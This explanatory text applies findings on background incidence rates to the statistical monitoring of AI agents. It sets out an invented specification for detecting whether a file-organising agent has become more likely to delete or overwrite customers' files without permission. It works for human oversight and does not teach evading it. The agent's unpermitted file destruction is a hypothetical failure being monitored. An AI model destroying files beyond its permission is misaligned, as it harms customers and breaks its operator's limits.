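In *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation*, Ostropolets, Li and colleagues (2022) systematically varied the choices used to calculate background incidence rates in 12 databases. Age had the largest effect, with rates up to 1,000 times as high in one age group as in another. The choice of database changed rates by a factor of up to 100. Calendar time had much less effect. Rates rose slightly from 2017 to 2019 and fell in some databases in 2020, and seasonal effects were small.

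The starting point of the window also had a large effect on the rate. When Ostropolets and colleagues counted cases over two days, starting at a visit to a doctor gave a rate about 27 times as high as starting on 1 January. Over 28 days, the rate was 1.4 times as high. People often see a doctor because they are already ill, and doctors discover conditions when they examine patients. The effect was smaller for routine check-ups but didn't disappear.

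An AI evaluator can mistake normal behaviour for an anomaly by starting the recent window when a customer complains. Suppose an agent fails an average of once every 100 days. A random two-day window contains 0.02 failures on average, but one that starts with a reported failure always contains at least one. The failure rate then looks at least fifty times as high as normal, even if the agent hasn't changed. Recent windows should therefore start on fixed dates or at a software release. If a window has to start with a complaint, the baseline should consist of periods that followed earlier complaints.

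The large effects of age and database suggest that an AI evaluator should first match the task mix and how the system records failures. But the small effect of calendar year probably doesn't apply to models, because they can change much faster than populations.

### A completed specification

In this invented example, an agent organises customers' files and makes 10,000 runs a week. Its operator wants to know whether it has become more likely to destroy files. The team finished the specification on 17 July 2026, three days before monitoring began.

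| Entry | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the agent worse than in its first half-year? | Customers signed up because of its record in those months. |
| Failure | The agent deletes or overwrites a file without permission. Repeats for one customer on one day count once, but the team logs every lost file. | Such repeats usually share a cause, and the limits assume independent failures. |
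| Runs | All customer runs of one model version at the default settings, with one grader. The system prompt and tools may change. | Changes to the prompt or tools could cause a deterioration, so matching on them could hide it. |
| Baseline | 5 January to 5 July 2026. The 26 weeks contain 520 failures, or 20 a week. | The average has a standard error of only 0.9 failures, and the team wants to detect a rise of ten. |
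| Fixed or moving | Fixed | A slow rise can't become part of the baseline. |
| Gap | 6 to 19 July | The team needs two weeks to check late reports of faults in the baseline period. |
| Recent window | Each week from Monday to Sunday, starting on 20 July | It includes every weekday, and complaints don't start the clock. |
| Limit for reading the logs | 27 failures in a week | The team considers a miss 50 times as costly as a false alarm, which takes one afternoon to check. |
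| Limit for blocking deletions | 34 failures in a week | Blocking disrupts customers' work, so the team accepts only about one false alarm in 370 weeks. |
| Slow changes | CUSUM with an allowance of 2.5 and a threshold of 18 | It detects a rise to 25 failures a week in seven or eight weeks on average. |
| Excluded weeks | Only weeks with a cause that engineers have found and removed. There are none so far. | Excluding weeks just because they were bad would make the limits too low. |
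| Reset | Only for a new model version, after 20 weeks of data and a side-by-side run with the old version | The side-by-side run shows whether the new version is worse, which a reset alone would hide. |
| Quiet-date test | The team compared each baseline week with the other 25. Three weeks reached 27 failures. | Chance alone would produce about two, so the lower limit works roughly as intended. |
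| Planted change | The team added ten failures a week from each of 20 past dates. The rule signalled within two weeks in 18 trials. | The formula predicts 18 or 19, so the delay is acceptable. |
| Other results to report | A comparison with the previous four weeks, and a total reweighted to the baseline's task mix | They help explain a rise. Neither can trigger an alarm, so they add no false alarms. |
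| Amendments | The team dates and explains each one, and reports the old verdict beside the new one for three months. | Readers can see whether the amendment changed the verdict. |
| Outside copy | An auditor received the specification on 17 July. | The team can't rewrite it unnoticed after seeing the results. |

Suppose the agent fails 24, 26, 25 and 25 times in the four weeks from 17 August, then 29 times in the week of 14 September. This exceeds the limit of 27, so an engineer reads the logs. The 29 failures are 2.0 standard deviations above the baseline but only 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the previous four weeks. If CUSUM was zero before 17 August, it is now 16.5, just below its threshold.

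The engineer should therefore look at changes from mid-August as well as last week's. Over the five weeks, the agent failed 129 times, which is 2.9 standard deviations above the expected 100. But the engineer chose those five weeks after seeing the counts, so that figure is a reason to look at August's changes but can't count as a test result.
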